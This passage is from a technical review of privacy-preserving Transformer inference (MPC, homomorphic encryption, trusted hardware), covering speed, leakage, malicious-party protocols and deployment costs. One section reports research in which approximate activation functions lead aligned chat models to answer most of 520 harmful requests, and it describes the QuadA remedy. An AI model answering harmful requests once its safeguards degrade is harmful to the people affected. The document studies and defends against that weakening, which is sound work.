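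That choice is easy on ordinary hardware but hard under MPC, because the parties must rank the tokens and fetch the chosen ones without learning which they are. A direct version of the idea took between 86 and 226 seconds per token, while using the full store took 75.5. MPCache therefore ranks blocks of neighbouring tokens instead of single ones. It estimates how well a block fits the new query q from the largest and smallest values in the block's keys:

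fit ≈ q · (0.6 × largest + 0.4 × smallest)

The parties can prepare the bracket once per block, so each estimate needs no comparisons. Neighbouring layers also share the same choice.

With PUMA's three-party protocols, the time per token fell from 75.5 seconds to between 36 and 58 seconds, depending on the task and on how much of the store the parties kept. This required no retraining. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the score fell from 31.2 to 30.3 when the model used 5% of the store. On a test of finding the right passage, it fell from 32.5 to 19.8 because the model needed tokens that the parties had skipped.

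Comet avoids computing zeros. In large models with ReLU, over 90% of the activation outputs are zero, and more than half of the attention heads in some models contribute almost nothing. A small network, which also runs on secret shares, predicts which values will be zero. The parties secretly shuffle the predictions before revealing them, so they learn how many values to skip but not which ones. Skipping a value also removes the matrix products before and after it. Yan and colleagues built Comet on CrypTen and measured the time in minutes to the first token after a 512-token prompt, using a version of LLaMA-2-7B already retrained with ReLU.

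| Method | 100 megabits/s | 1 gigabit/s | 5 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA's functions | 722.7 | 70.4 | 14.9 |
| MPCFormer's functions | 575.5 | 44.0 | 9.5 |
| Comet | 194.8 | 25.8 | 7.0 |

MPCFormer's functions save only about a third of the time at the highest speed, even before counting their effect on quality. For 16 tokens, Yan and colleagues report 1,464 seconds with Comet and 3,945 with PUMA's functions. Excluding the first token, that is about 70 seconds per token with Comet and about 200 with PUMA's functions. Comet lowered the model's scores by 1.5 points on average, for example from 44.5 to 42.8 on a general-knowledge test.

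### Without a helper, and with many experts

Two-party systems without a dealer are also inefficient at generating text. BOLT packs values from many tokens into each ciphertext, but a decoding step has only one new token, so most of the space stays empty. BOLT also cannot store encrypted results from earlier steps, so it reprocesses the entire text for every token.

*Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoGen, which packs the data differently in the two stages and keeps the keys and values encrypted on the server. Homomorphic ciphertexts collect noise with each operation, so the client and server refresh them from time to time. On GPT-2, one of the 12 layers took 9.6 seconds for a text of 64 tokens and 65.6 seconds for 512. At that rate, all 12 layers would take about two minutes per token for the short text and 13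 minutes for the long one, for which BOLT would need about 45 minutes. Perplexity on encyclopedia text was 30.66, compared with 30.63 without encryption.

Many large models save work with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only one or a few of many feed-forward networks. Under MPC this choice has to stay secret, because it depends on the user's text. Running every expert and discarding the unwanted results would hide the choice but remove the saving. Shen and colleagues instead have the parties prepare an encrypted 1 for the chosen expert and an encrypted 0 for each of the others. The server multiplies each expert's weights by its encrypted 1 or 0 and adds up the results. If two experts have the weights 5 and 8 and the second is chosen, the server computes 0 × 5 + 1 × 8 and gets an encrypted 8 without knowing which expert it came from. It then runs only the chosen expert,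 using these encrypted weights.

A model with seven billion parameters and 128 experts took 12.1 minutes to process eight input tokens on a fast network with SecMoE, and 32.3 minutes with BumbleBee. Both times are for a whole run, not for each token generated. Shen and colleagues tested accuracy only on classification tasks, so the effect on generated text is unknown.

Dealer-based systems with fast graphics cards, such as SIGMA and FuseFSS, also run GPT-type models without retraining.

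### Has anyone distilled a general chat model?

Marill's chat test comes closest. Rathee and colleagues had no task dataset for chat, so they distilled the three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA on ShareGPT, a varied collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared. They scored the result on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups. Merging heads kept 87% of the fully fine-tuned model's score, the weakest result for any single change on any task.

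That model kept its original softmax and activation function. Rathee and colleagues report 2ReLU results only on code. Liang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 2ReLU on everyday conversations, where its BERTScore fell from 0.840 to 0.816, but GPT-2 is far too small to be a useful general assistant. None of these groups distilled a general chat model of even three billion parameters with MPCFormer's kind of function replacement.

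## What does the protection cover, and what does it leave exposed?

The security proofs behind MPCFormer and most later systems guarantee that a semi-honest party learns nothing beyond its own input and output, as long as the helpers don't collude. The proofs don't cover a party that cheats, information revealed by the answers, or changes in the model's behaviour after a developer replaces its functions.

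### What both sides can still see

According to Das and colleagues, both parties usually know the length of the text and the model's architecture. In MPCFormer, the architecture includes the replacement functions, because both parties must compute Quad and 2Quad with the same public coefficients.

A system can also expose the number of texts in a batch, the number of tokens and the volume of traffic. Das and colleagues found that some papers include these leaks in the formal security analysis, some explicitly exclude them, and some don't mention them.

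The provider can tell a one-line question from a pasted contract by length alone. The user can hide the length by padding every text to the same size, but padding a 128-token text to 512 tokens multiplies the number of attention scores by 16. If the model generates text, the provider can also count the tokens in the answer, because each one takes a separate pass. To hide that number, the parties would have to run a fixed number of passes and discard any extra output.

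Some speedups reveal more. In Comet, for example, both parties learn how many values they skipped, and that number depends on the user's text.

### What a cheating party can do

With additive sharing, either party can change a secret value by changing its own share, and the other party won't notice. Suppose a classifier's last layer computes 2h₁ + 5h₂, where the weights 2 and 5 belong to the provider, and the user receives the result. If h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 4, the user gets 26. The user then runs the same text again and adds 1 to their share of h₂. The parties now compute with h₂ = 5, so the user gets 31, and the difference of 5 is the provider's weight for h₂.

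The vectors in BERT-base have 768 entries, so a cheating user who sees the raw scores could recover all the output layer's weights in 769 runs, apart from rounding errors. A cheating provider could similarly alter its share of the final answer to change what the user receives.

*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) is the first system to protect models such as BERT and GPT-2 against malicious parties. The user splits the input and the model's owner splits the weights among three servers, using the same replicated sharing as PUMA. The protection holds as long as at most one server cheats. If the honest servers detect cheating, they stop. A cheating server can therefore block an answer, but it can't falsify one or learn anything from the attempt.

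Replicated sharing already helps catch cheating, because two servers hold every share and their copies must agree. For other steps, the servers use a secret key α, which none of them knows in full, to compute a tag αx for a value x. If α = 7 and x = 3, the tag is 21. If a cheating server changes x to 4, the correct tag becomes 28, and the server can't adjust the tag without knowing α.

Comparisons need more work. To check whether x is smaller than y, the servers write both numbers in binary. For each position, they compute the bit of x minus the bit of y, plus 1, plus the number of higher positions where the bits differ. One of these values is zero exactly when x is smaller than y. For x = 3 (0011) and y = 5 (0101), the values are 1, 0, 3 and 3. For x = 7 (0111) and y = 5, they are 1, 1, 2 and 2, so 7 is not smaller.

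The servers look for the zero with function secret sharing, as in SIGMA, but without an outside dealer. Each server makes keys for the other two. A pair of keys encodes a function that is 1 at one secret position and 0 everywhere else. A dishonest key maker could encode a value other than 1 or lie about the position. To catch this, the two recipients expand their keys into shares of the full table of values before the input arrives. They check that the entries add up to 1, and that the sum of each entry times its position matches the position the key maker secret-shared with them. For the table 0, 0, 1, 0, counting from 0, the first sum is 1 and the second is 2.

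### What the defence costs

Cheng and colleagues also timed a version of their system without the checks, which isolates the cost of the defence. These are the results for BERT-base with 128 tokens, on a network with a bandwidth of 1 gigabit per second and a delay of 0.5 milliseconds:

| Security | Online time (s) | Offline time (s) | Online data (GB) | Offline data (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | 20.1 | 323.3 | 1.15 | 40.4 |
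| Malicious | 59.5 | 547.7 | 4.60 | 67.4 |

The checks triple the online time and quadruple the online traffic. The online and offline phases together take 10.1 minutes instead of 5.7. On a slower network (400 megabits per second with a 4-millisecond delay), the protected version takes 2.4 minutes online and 22 minutes offline.

The paper reports that this system is at least as fast online as semi-honest ones. BumbleBee took 184.9 seconds on the same machines, about three times as long as the protected system's online phase. But BumbleBee has no offline phase in this comparison, and the protected system took 607 seconds in total. Likewise, on a 5-gigabit network, PUMA took 44 seconds in total, while the protected system took 26 seconds online and 109 offline. The servers can prepare keys while they are idle, but every text needs new ones.

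The system needs no retraining, but it loses some accuracy, mainly because it uses shorter number formats to save time. The score on QNLI fell from 90.6 to 89.1, and on RTE from 69.7 to 68.6. With 64-bit numbers throughout, each score fell by 0.4 points, but the servers took longer and exchanged more data.

Replacing functions might save more time against malicious parties than against semi-honest ones. In Privformer, an earlier three-party system with malicious security, comparisons took about half the time on a fast network and over 80% on a slow one. Quad and 2Quad need no comparisons. Cheng and colleagues reject such replacements because distillation requires data that many providers lack. Neither they nor Li and colleagues measured how much time the replacements could save.

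This defence doesn't carry over to the setting that MPCFormer describes, which has only a user and a provider. Cheng and colleagues call maliciously secure two-party inference for Transformers an open challenge. Even a maliciously secure protocol only guarantees that the servers run the agreed computation on the numbers they were given. The user still can't tell whether the provider supplied its best model or a worse one of the same shape.

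### What the answers reveal

Dong and colleagues state that PUMA can't defend against attacks based on inference results. The same limit applies to the other systems, because every answer contains information about the model that produced it.

A user can copy a model by distillation, much as MPCFormer trains its student. They send many texts, collect the answers and train their own model to reproduce them. MPC hides the attention matrices and hidden states that MPCFormer's student learns from, but a student can learn a lot from the outputs alone, as one did in the digit test by Hinton and colleagues.

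The provider can make copying harder by having the protocol reveal only the winning label instead of a score for every class. This takes a few more comparisons and hides the small probabilities that are useful for distillation. The provider can also limit the number of queries, but it can't look for suspicious ones because it can't read them. The slowness of MPC also gives some protection. At 59 seconds per text, 10,000 queries in a row would take about a week, while at FuseFSS's 1.15 seconds they would take about three hours.

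Answers can also expose the training data. Models tend to be more confident about texts they trained on, so an unusually high confidence score can suggest that a particular medical record was in the training set. Dong and colleagues mention differential privacy as a remedy but don't study it. When used in training, it adds random noise so that no single example can change the model much. This limits what the answers reveal about any one record, but it doesn't stop a user from copying the model.

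Leakage through answers is a bigger problem when the person who reads the answer doesn't own the input. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who holds a patient's record, and Bob, who wants to know whether the symptoms fit a particular diagnosis. Bob should learn the answer without seeing the record's sensitive details. Duddu and He run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's owner. They point out that the hardware protects the computation but doesn't stop the model from repeating the record in its answer.

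They therefore train the model to resist questions meant to extract sensitive details, and add a monitor that rewords answers containing them. These safeguards lowered the model's scores on other tasks by less than six percentage points. An MPC system would need similar safeguards in this situation, and the parties would have to run the monitor on secret shares as well, which would take more time.

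### Is the altered model easier to fool?

Li and colleagues were concerned that the replacement functions could make the model more sensitive to small changes in its input, which accuracy on ordinary test texts doesn't measure. They tested BERT-base and its distilled student with four published attacks, which alter a text until the classifier gives the wrong answer. Three of the attacks use only the model's output scores, and the fourth, HotFlip, uses its gradients.

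The student did slightly worse than the original against the three score-based attacks. BERT-Attack, for example, succeeded 91% of the time against the student and 88% against the original. HotFlip succeeded less often against the student (51%) than against the original (55%). Li and colleagues conclude that the effect on robustness is moderate.

The score-based results matter more for private inference because a user can carry out those attacks with only the model's answers, while HotFlip needs the weights, which MPC hides. The student's lower HotFlip rate may not mean that it is more robust. Quad's slope changes quickly with its input, so the gradient may be a poor guide to which word to change. Li and colleagues don't report how many texts they used, so differences of three or four points may be due to chance. The original model was also so easy to fool that BERT-Attack's success rate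 had little room to rise.

### Do safety refusals survive approximation?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, a process called safety alignment. Refusals are especially important in private inference because the provider can't read prompts or answers, and so can't filter them in the usual way.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, tested whether approximate activation functions weaken this training. They used ten open chat models from the Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen families and seven techniques for speeding up inference. Four replace functions with polynomials for private inference: Iron, BOLT and BumbleBee under MPC, and NEXUS under homomorphic encryption. The other three set small values to zero or store values with fewer bits.

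The researchers gave the models 520 harmful requests and used a classifier to count the harmful answers. To check that the models still worked, they measured perplexity on encyclopedia text, where lower is better. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Approximation | Harmful requests answered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 8.05 |
| Iron | 58.1% | 43.74 |
| BOLT | 35.8% | 15.81 |
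| BumbleBee | 20.6% | 11.28 |
| Smallest 50% of values set to zero | 57.1% | 8.57 |
| Values stored in 8 bits (SmoothQuant) | 41.9% | 9.56 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models lose their safety training before they lose their usefulness. That fits the row with half the values set to zero, where perplexity barely rose. It fits the MPC rows less well, because perplexity rose by 40% for BumbleBee and more than fivefold for Iron.

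The researchers also added random noise to all ten models and recorded the noise level that produced the highest rate of harmful answers. With noise at the input to the feed-forward network, perplexity stayed within 15% of the original in five models. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, harmful answers rose from 1.3% to 56.7% while perplexity rose from 7.84 to 7.91. In the other five models, perplexity rose by at least 65%, so safety and usefulness declined together.

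Another weakness of the MPC results is that Zhang and colleagues simulated the polynomials with random noise of a theoretically equivalent size instead of running them. Experiments with real MPC approximations show much smaller effects on perplexity. PUMA, whose GELU resembles BumbleBee's, left GPT-2's perplexity almost unchanged. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 37.5 to 37.6 with 64-bit numbers and to 38.4 with the shorter formats. GPT-2 is much smaller than Llama, so these results may not carry over, but the simulated noise probably exaggerates the errors of accurate protocols.

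### Why refusals weaken, and how to protect them

Almost all the damage came from errors in the first few layers. Zhang and colleagues also compared the vectors that harmful and harmless prompts produce in the first layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful prompts formed a distinct cluster without approximation, but with it they spread out and overlapped with the harmless ones. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, fell from 0.52 to 0.40. The researchers think the model no longer recognizes some harmful requests as harmful.

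Their remedy, QuadA (unrelated to MPCFormer's Quad), adds noise to the sensitive early layers during safety training, at the level that did the most harm in the tests. It also adds a second term to the training objective that rewards the model for keeping the first-layer vectors similar, which restores the separate cluster of harmful prompts.

After the same safety training without noise, the models gave harmful answers to between 36% and 81% of the requests when approximation errors were present. With QuadA, the rate was at most about 1% in all ten models. The developer applies QuadA once, before releasing the model, so a company that later approximates the functions needs no safety data of its own.

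Zhang and colleagues studied only techniques that need no training, so they didn't test MPCFormer's replacement functions or distillation. They mention that a provider could replace the functions first, as in MPCFormer, and then repeat the safety training, but they set this option aside because many providers lack the data and computing power.

It is therefore unknown whether a distilled chat model would keep its teacher's refusals. A training set of ordinary questions contains few requests that the teacher would refuse, so the student would have few refusals to imitate. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. A provider that distils a chat model for MPC would need to include harmful requests in the training texts and test the student's refusals before deployment, because it couldn't check them in private conversations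 afterwards.

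## What would deployment cost today, and how do the alternatives compare?

On 30 November 2026 the Belgian company Belfort put a chatbot online that computes on encrypted text and generates about two tokens per second. Trusted hardware can run larger models at almost normal speed. A provider considering MPC with a distilled model now has to compare it with both, on more than running time over a fast network.

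### One film review over a slow line

The published speedups for MPCFormer were measured on nearby machines. The table instead assumes that the two parties share a 100 Mbps connection with an 80 ms delay, the slow setting in which Pang and colleagues timed BOLT. *SecFormer* reports how much data BERT-base transfers for one 512-token text, and the rest of the table is calculated from those measurements.

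| | Original functions on CrypTen | Quad and 2Quad |
|---|---|---|
| Data the parties exchange | 82.9 GB | 6.5 GB |
| Time to send it | 111 min | 9 min |
| Waiting for rounds, at least | 2.4 min | 1.2 min |
| Time to deliver the dealer's random numbers beforehand | about 28 min | about 3 min |

The waiting time is a minimum because it counts only the main operations, which need at least 153 rounds per layer with the original functions and 75 with the replacements. Local computation adds about a minute at most.

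The last row assumes that the dealer and the parties use shared seeds to reduce traffic. Seeds can generate five of the six shares in a Beaver triple, so the dealer must send only one share of c. That is 64 bits for every 256 bits the parties later exchange, or about a quarter of the online traffic. For squarings, the dealer sends half as much as the parties exchange, so MPCFormer's overall ratio is a little higher.

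After the text arrives, the answer takes about 114 minutes with the original functions and about ten with the replacements. That is a speedup of about 11 times, compared with 3.8 times on SecFormer's fast network, because bandwidth is the bottleneck on this line. Even with the replacements, the line could handle only about 140 film reviews a day.

Faster comparison protocols don't remove this problem. With FuseFSS, the dealer-based system from Ma and colleagues, the parties exchange only 1.8 gigabytes for a 128-token text, which takes about two and a half minutes here. But the dealer must also deliver 13.7 gigabytes of keys, which takes 18 minutes, and each text needs new keys.

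### Moving the traffic away from the user

A provider can keep the heavy traffic off the user's slow connection by taking the user out of the computation. In *SecFormer*, the user and the provider split their private data into shares and send them to two computing servers, while a third server supplies random numbers. That traffic then runs between data centres, and the user only uploads shares of the text and downloads shares of the answer.

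This makes the service usable from a phone, but the traffic still costs money. If a cloud company charged five cents per gigabyte leaving its network, the traffic for one review would cost about $4.15 with the original functions and 32 cents with Quad and 2Quad. A million reviews would cost about $325,000 even with the replacements.

Traffic within one data centre is usually much cheaper than traffic between data centres, and the delay is far shorter. But the servers protect the user only if their operators don't collude, and putting all three in one company's building gives little assurance of that. The provider therefore has to find independent operators willing to place their machines close together.

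### The upkeep of a distilled model

Distillation needs little computing time. Liu, Guan and colleagues converted BERT-base for one film-comment task in five and a half hours on a single older GPU. A provider that updated 20 such classifiers every month would need about 1,300 GPU hours a year, a small expense for a company that runs a language service.

Preparing a model for deployment also takes considerable effort. *SecFormer* describes choosing each teacher from fine-tuning runs with four learning rates, two batch sizes and three training lengths, which gives up to 24 combinations. Distilling the student then took 10 to 50 epochs, depending on the task. Changing the model or the text length also requires rechecking the scaling constant in the faster division protocol.

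Whenever the teacher changes, the provider must distil a new student and repeat the tests for accuracy, robustness and, in a chat model, refusals. It can't copy even a small correction from the teacher's weights into the student's, because distillation has adjusted the student's weights to suit different functions. If the provider also sells an ordinary version of the service, its two models will sometimes give different answers to the same text, and it must explain the difference to customers.

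Access to data is probably the hardest part of deployment. MPCFormer distils the model on data from the target task, so a hospital's classifier needs hospital texts. Providers often improve a model by studying what users send, but a private service hides those texts. The provider can't tell when customers start sending a new kind of document on which the student no longer matches the teacher. It would have to ask some customers for samples or rely on complaints.

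A provider that uses accurate protocols such as PUMA's or SIGMA's avoids the upkeep of a distilled model, because the protected model is the original one. Distillation is therefore worthwhile only if its traffic savings justify that upkeep. The savings may be large enough on a slow connection, but the gain is much smaller on a fast one with modern comparison protocols.

### Why the published figures are hard to compare

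Someone choosing between these systems would naturally start from the published running times. Das and colleagues tested whether that is possible. They recorded the conditions behind each of their 62 systems' main results and compared every system with every other, 1,891 pairs in all. Two results count as directly comparable only if they pass eight checks:

- what the system protects
- which parties take part and how they may misbehave
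- the type of model and task
- how closely the protected model follows the original
- which phases of the work the time includes
- whether the time is an average over a batch
- the network
- whether the paper reports enough to judge

Only 395 pairs use the same kind of workload. Requiring the same closeness to the original model leaves 277, and also requiring the same security assumptions and accounting leaves 58. Only one pair passes the remaining checks, Euston and NEXUS, which are both based on homomorphic encryption. They match because Euston's developers reimplemented NEXUS for their own tests. Even these two papers differ on whether running time includes the work on the user's machine.

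Das and colleagues class BOLT and BumbleBee as a pair that readers can describe but not rank, even though both run BERT-base between a client and a server and pass six checks. BOLT's paper doesn't state whether its time is an average over a batch, and BumbleBee's gives the number of rounds only for separate components.

The finding that few pairs are comparable is more reliable than the exact count of one. Das and colleagues had a language model label the papers without seeing the human labels. Its labels matched the human ones for the cryptographic method in 98% of papers but for the arrangement of parties in only 63%, and differences in that arrangement are the most common reason pairs are not comparable. The researchers then rechecked the papers and corrected 4% of the recorded fields. If every missing detail counted in a pair's favour, 93 pairs would be comparable, still under 5%.

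The labels also don't distinguish systems that rely on a dealer from those that don't, a difference that matters here. The audit's group of 14 systems without outright conflicts includes MPCFormer, BOLT and BumbleBee, but of these three only MPCFormer relies on a dealer.

### Where the speedups come from

Das and colleagues also asked what produced each system's main speedup. This is the largest factor in each paper:

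| Main source of the speedup | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better protocol | 22 |
| Different workload, or a less exact model | 17 |
| Several factors with none dominant | 11 |
| Weaker security assumptions | 5 |
| Faster single component, not a whole system | 4 |
| Different hardware or network | 3 |

Better protocols contributed to the speedup in 49 of the 62 papers. But all 22 papers in the top row also changed something else, such as the batch size or the hardware, so no paper's main speedup comes from a better protocol alone.

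This judgement is less certain than the comparability test, because the second reading agreed with the human label in only 60% of papers. The progress can still be real, since a provider can benefit from both a better protocol and a shorter text. But it is hard to predict how much a speedup will help on other hardware.

Rerunning the systems would be a better way to estimate deployment costs and compare the alternatives than auditing their papers. Das and colleagues point to a study by Chen, Lu and colleagues, presented at USENIX Security 2026, that classified 61 frameworks and reran representative ones in standard configurations, including slow networks.

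### From 13 billion parameters to 70 billion

The largest protected model grew from 0.34 billion parameters with Iron in 2022 to seven billion with PUMA in 2023 and 13 billion with SIGMA in 2024. No conventional system had gone further by July 2026, when Das and colleagues closed their collection, although public models had passed a trillion parameters. Das and colleagues exclude a 70-billion-parameter result because that system encrypts only part of the model, and a 16.4-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model because it uses only about 2.8 billion parameters for each token.

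To estimate what larger models would cost, the researchers collected 256 measurements from 20 systems and assumed that cost grows as a power of the number of parameters P:

cost ∝ P^β

The scaling exponent β was fitted separately for each system that had been timed at several model sizes. For the size of SIGMA's keys, β is 0.72. A model with 70 billion parameters is 5.4 times as large as one with 13 billion, and 5.4^0.72 is about 3.4, so the smaller model's 419 gigabytes of keys become about 1.4 terabytes. Delivering them over a link of 9.4 gigabits per second would take about 20 minutes. For systems with only one large measurement, that figure was scaled according to how each kind of work should grow.

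These are their estimates for one pass through the model, which produces one token:

| System | Measured, 7 to 13 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (dealer, online phase only) | 23–38 s | 115 s | 6.4 min |
| PUMA (three parties) | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee (client and server) | 14 min | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| NEXUS (homomorphic, batch of 32) | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
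| NEXUS (homomorphic, single query) | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model needs tens of milliseconds per token, so private inference is between a thousand and a hundred thousand times slower. At 115 seconds per token, a 200-token reply would take more than six hours. On a 100-megabit line, sending the data alone would take 24 to 77 minutes per token.

When the researchers fitted SIGMA's curve to the three smaller models, it predicted the running time at 13 billion parameters to within 7.7%. SIGMA's estimate for 70 billion parameters is a much longer extrapolation and is probably too low. The estimated time is only three times as long for a model with 5.4 times as many weights. The work in the matrix products grows at least in proportion to the weights, so it should take up a larger share of the time as models get larger. If the total running time grew in proportion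 to the weights, it would be about 205 seconds.

### A chatbot under homomorphic encryption

The estimates for homomorphic encryption are already out of date. They rest on NEXUS, which took 52 seconds per token on a model with eight billion parameters, a speed it reached only by processing 32 queries together. Earlier in 2026, *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) still described existing systems as far from practical deployment. Belfort's Bel-0 now runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model of the same size, for a single user. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) reports that it starts to answer within five seconds and then writes about two tokens per second, while the company's white paper gives 1.7 tokens per second.

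That is nearly 90 times faster than NEXUS, although Belfort used eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and NEXUS used four older A100s. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, as the audit assumes for NEXUS, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about five seconds per token on similar hardware, rather than several minutes. No one has tested this, and a larger model may not fit the same design.

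The user's device encrypts the prompt and sends it to the server. The server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers without further messages from the user. Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, reports that the server runs all 32 layers and chooses each next token this way. In a simpler design, the user's device would decrypt the scores after every pass, pick a token and send it back encrypted.

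Bel-0 uses the CKKS encryption scheme, which handles approximate real numbers. Since the server can only add and multiply, it has to approximate softmax and the other non-linear functions with polynomials. Each multiplication uses up part of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications. When the capacity runs out, the server performs a bootstrap, a slow operation that restores it without decrypting anything. Every layer needs bootstraps, which are a large part of why encrypted inference is slow. Bel-0 keeps the model's original weights, so Belfort has no distilled copy to maintain.

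The biggest difference from MPC is in network traffic. Belfort's *Current limitations*, a chapter of the white paper, estimates that a request with a 100-token answer takes about 1.4 megabytes of traffic, which a 100-megabit line carries in about a tenth of a second. MPCFormer's parties exchange 6.5 gigabytes to classify one film review. However, the server also needs evaluation keys, which let it compute on one user's ciphertexts without reading them. These keys take up about 45 gigabytes for each secret key, so uploading them would take the user an hour on the same line, but only once.

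### What Bel-0 can't do yet

The preview accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens and limits the prompt and answer together to 513 tokens. A 128-token prompt leaves room for a 385-token answer, which takes nearly four minutes to generate. Each conversation has one question and one answer, because keeping the history would need a longer context. The system serves one request at a time, so a single user occupies all eight expensive processors.

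4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026), a Belgian news report, cites WIRED's figure that Bel-0 costs 600 times as much to run as the unencrypted model. The report also describes Bel-0 as about 70 times slower. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $360 per million tokens. Belfort plans to serve several users at once in 2027 and suggests using the present system for overnight work such as classifying documents or summarizing records.

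The public preview doesn't yet provide the protection that the design allows. According to De Poorter's announcement, only the user holds the key, but all preview users share one secret key, and the white paper includes the seed that generates it. Anyone who obtains a preview ciphertext can decrypt it, so the company restricts the service to test data. Testers have run the system with their own keys, so the weakness is in the demonstration, not the encryption method.

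Individual keys would leave two other problems. The server would still see when a request arrives, which network address it comes from and how large it is. The server could also run a different model from the one it advertises, and the user would have no proof of which model ran. MPC with semi-honest security doesn't provide that proof either.

The company plans a model designed for encrypted computing in 2027 and, by 2029, hardware that would make encrypted inference cheaper than running a model in-house. It also plans later models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. These are a start-up's targets, but the progress from NEXUS to Bel-0 makes them more plausible than they would have been a year ago.

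### Trusted hardware

A TEE instead runs the model on readable text at full speed. Before sending any text, the user's software checks that the machine is a TEE running the right program, a procedure called remote attestation. When the program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded code and signs it with a secret key from its manufacturer. The user's software verifies the signature, compares the fingerprint with the one it expects, and then encrypts the text so that only this program can read it.

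*Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, Stanford, 2025) reports a prototype that ran a model with 32 billion parameters on an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode. With inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the protection added less than 1% to the response time. Most of the extra work is encryption at the boundary of the protected area, while the matrix products inside run as usual. A small model with short inputs probably slows down by a larger percentage, because it does less computing for each byte that crosses the boundary.

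TEEs also avoid most of the other difficulties. The provider keeps its original weights and needs no distillation, polynomial approximations or independent helper. Unlike Bel-0, attestation can prove which model is answering, because the fingerprint can include the model's weights.

The weakness is that the guarantee depends on a chip the provider holds. The user has to trust the manufacturer to protect its keys and to have designed the chip without exploitable flaws. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the attestation key from Intel processors. An attacker with such a key can sign a false fingerprint and convince users that an ordinary, readable machine is protected. Intel issued fixes, but users can't know whether someone has found another flaw.

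Software inside the environment is another risk. Attestation proves which program is running, but that program may still log prompts or contain a bug that leaks them. Someone the user trusts has to inspect the code that the fingerprint identifies, and repeat the inspection after every update.

The security of MPC and homomorphic encryption doesn't depend on the provider's hardware being secure. Bel-0's encryption has a stated security level of 128 bits, so the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Both methods cost far more than a TEE, so the choice depends on how much harm a breach of the hardware would do. For most business documents, the near-zero slowdown of a TEE is a strong reason to choose one. The case for cryptography is stronger when the provider is the threat and has both physical access and a strong motive, or when the text must stay secret for decades.

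### When the user could run the model instead

Bel-0 protects Llama 3.1 8B, a model that anyone can download. The model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, so a company with sensitive documents can run it on one ordinary graphics card without anyone outside seeing the text. The plain BERT models in most MPC experiments can also be downloaded and run locally. Encryption makes sense only if the weights are secret or the model is too large for the user's own machines.

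This leaves a narrow market for distilled MPC models. MPCFormer suits a small fine-tuned classifier with valuable private weights, such as one trained on a bank's fraud cases. The classifier answers in one pass, the bank already has the task data, and the parties can be servers on a fast link. By the audit's estimates, MPC would take minutes to hours per token for the models that users can't run themselves, which have hundreds of billions of parameters.

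Where cryptography is the right choice, Das and colleagues suggest choosing a method based on the main constraint. Homomorphic encryption, or a hybrid with few rounds, suits connections with high latency or low bandwidth. MPC does better on a fast local network, where rounds add little delay. The case for MPC is also stronger when an independent helper is available, because the helper makes comparisons more efficient. Homomorphic encryption is efficient for a classifier that runs overnight, since one ciphertext holds many values and the server can process many queries together.
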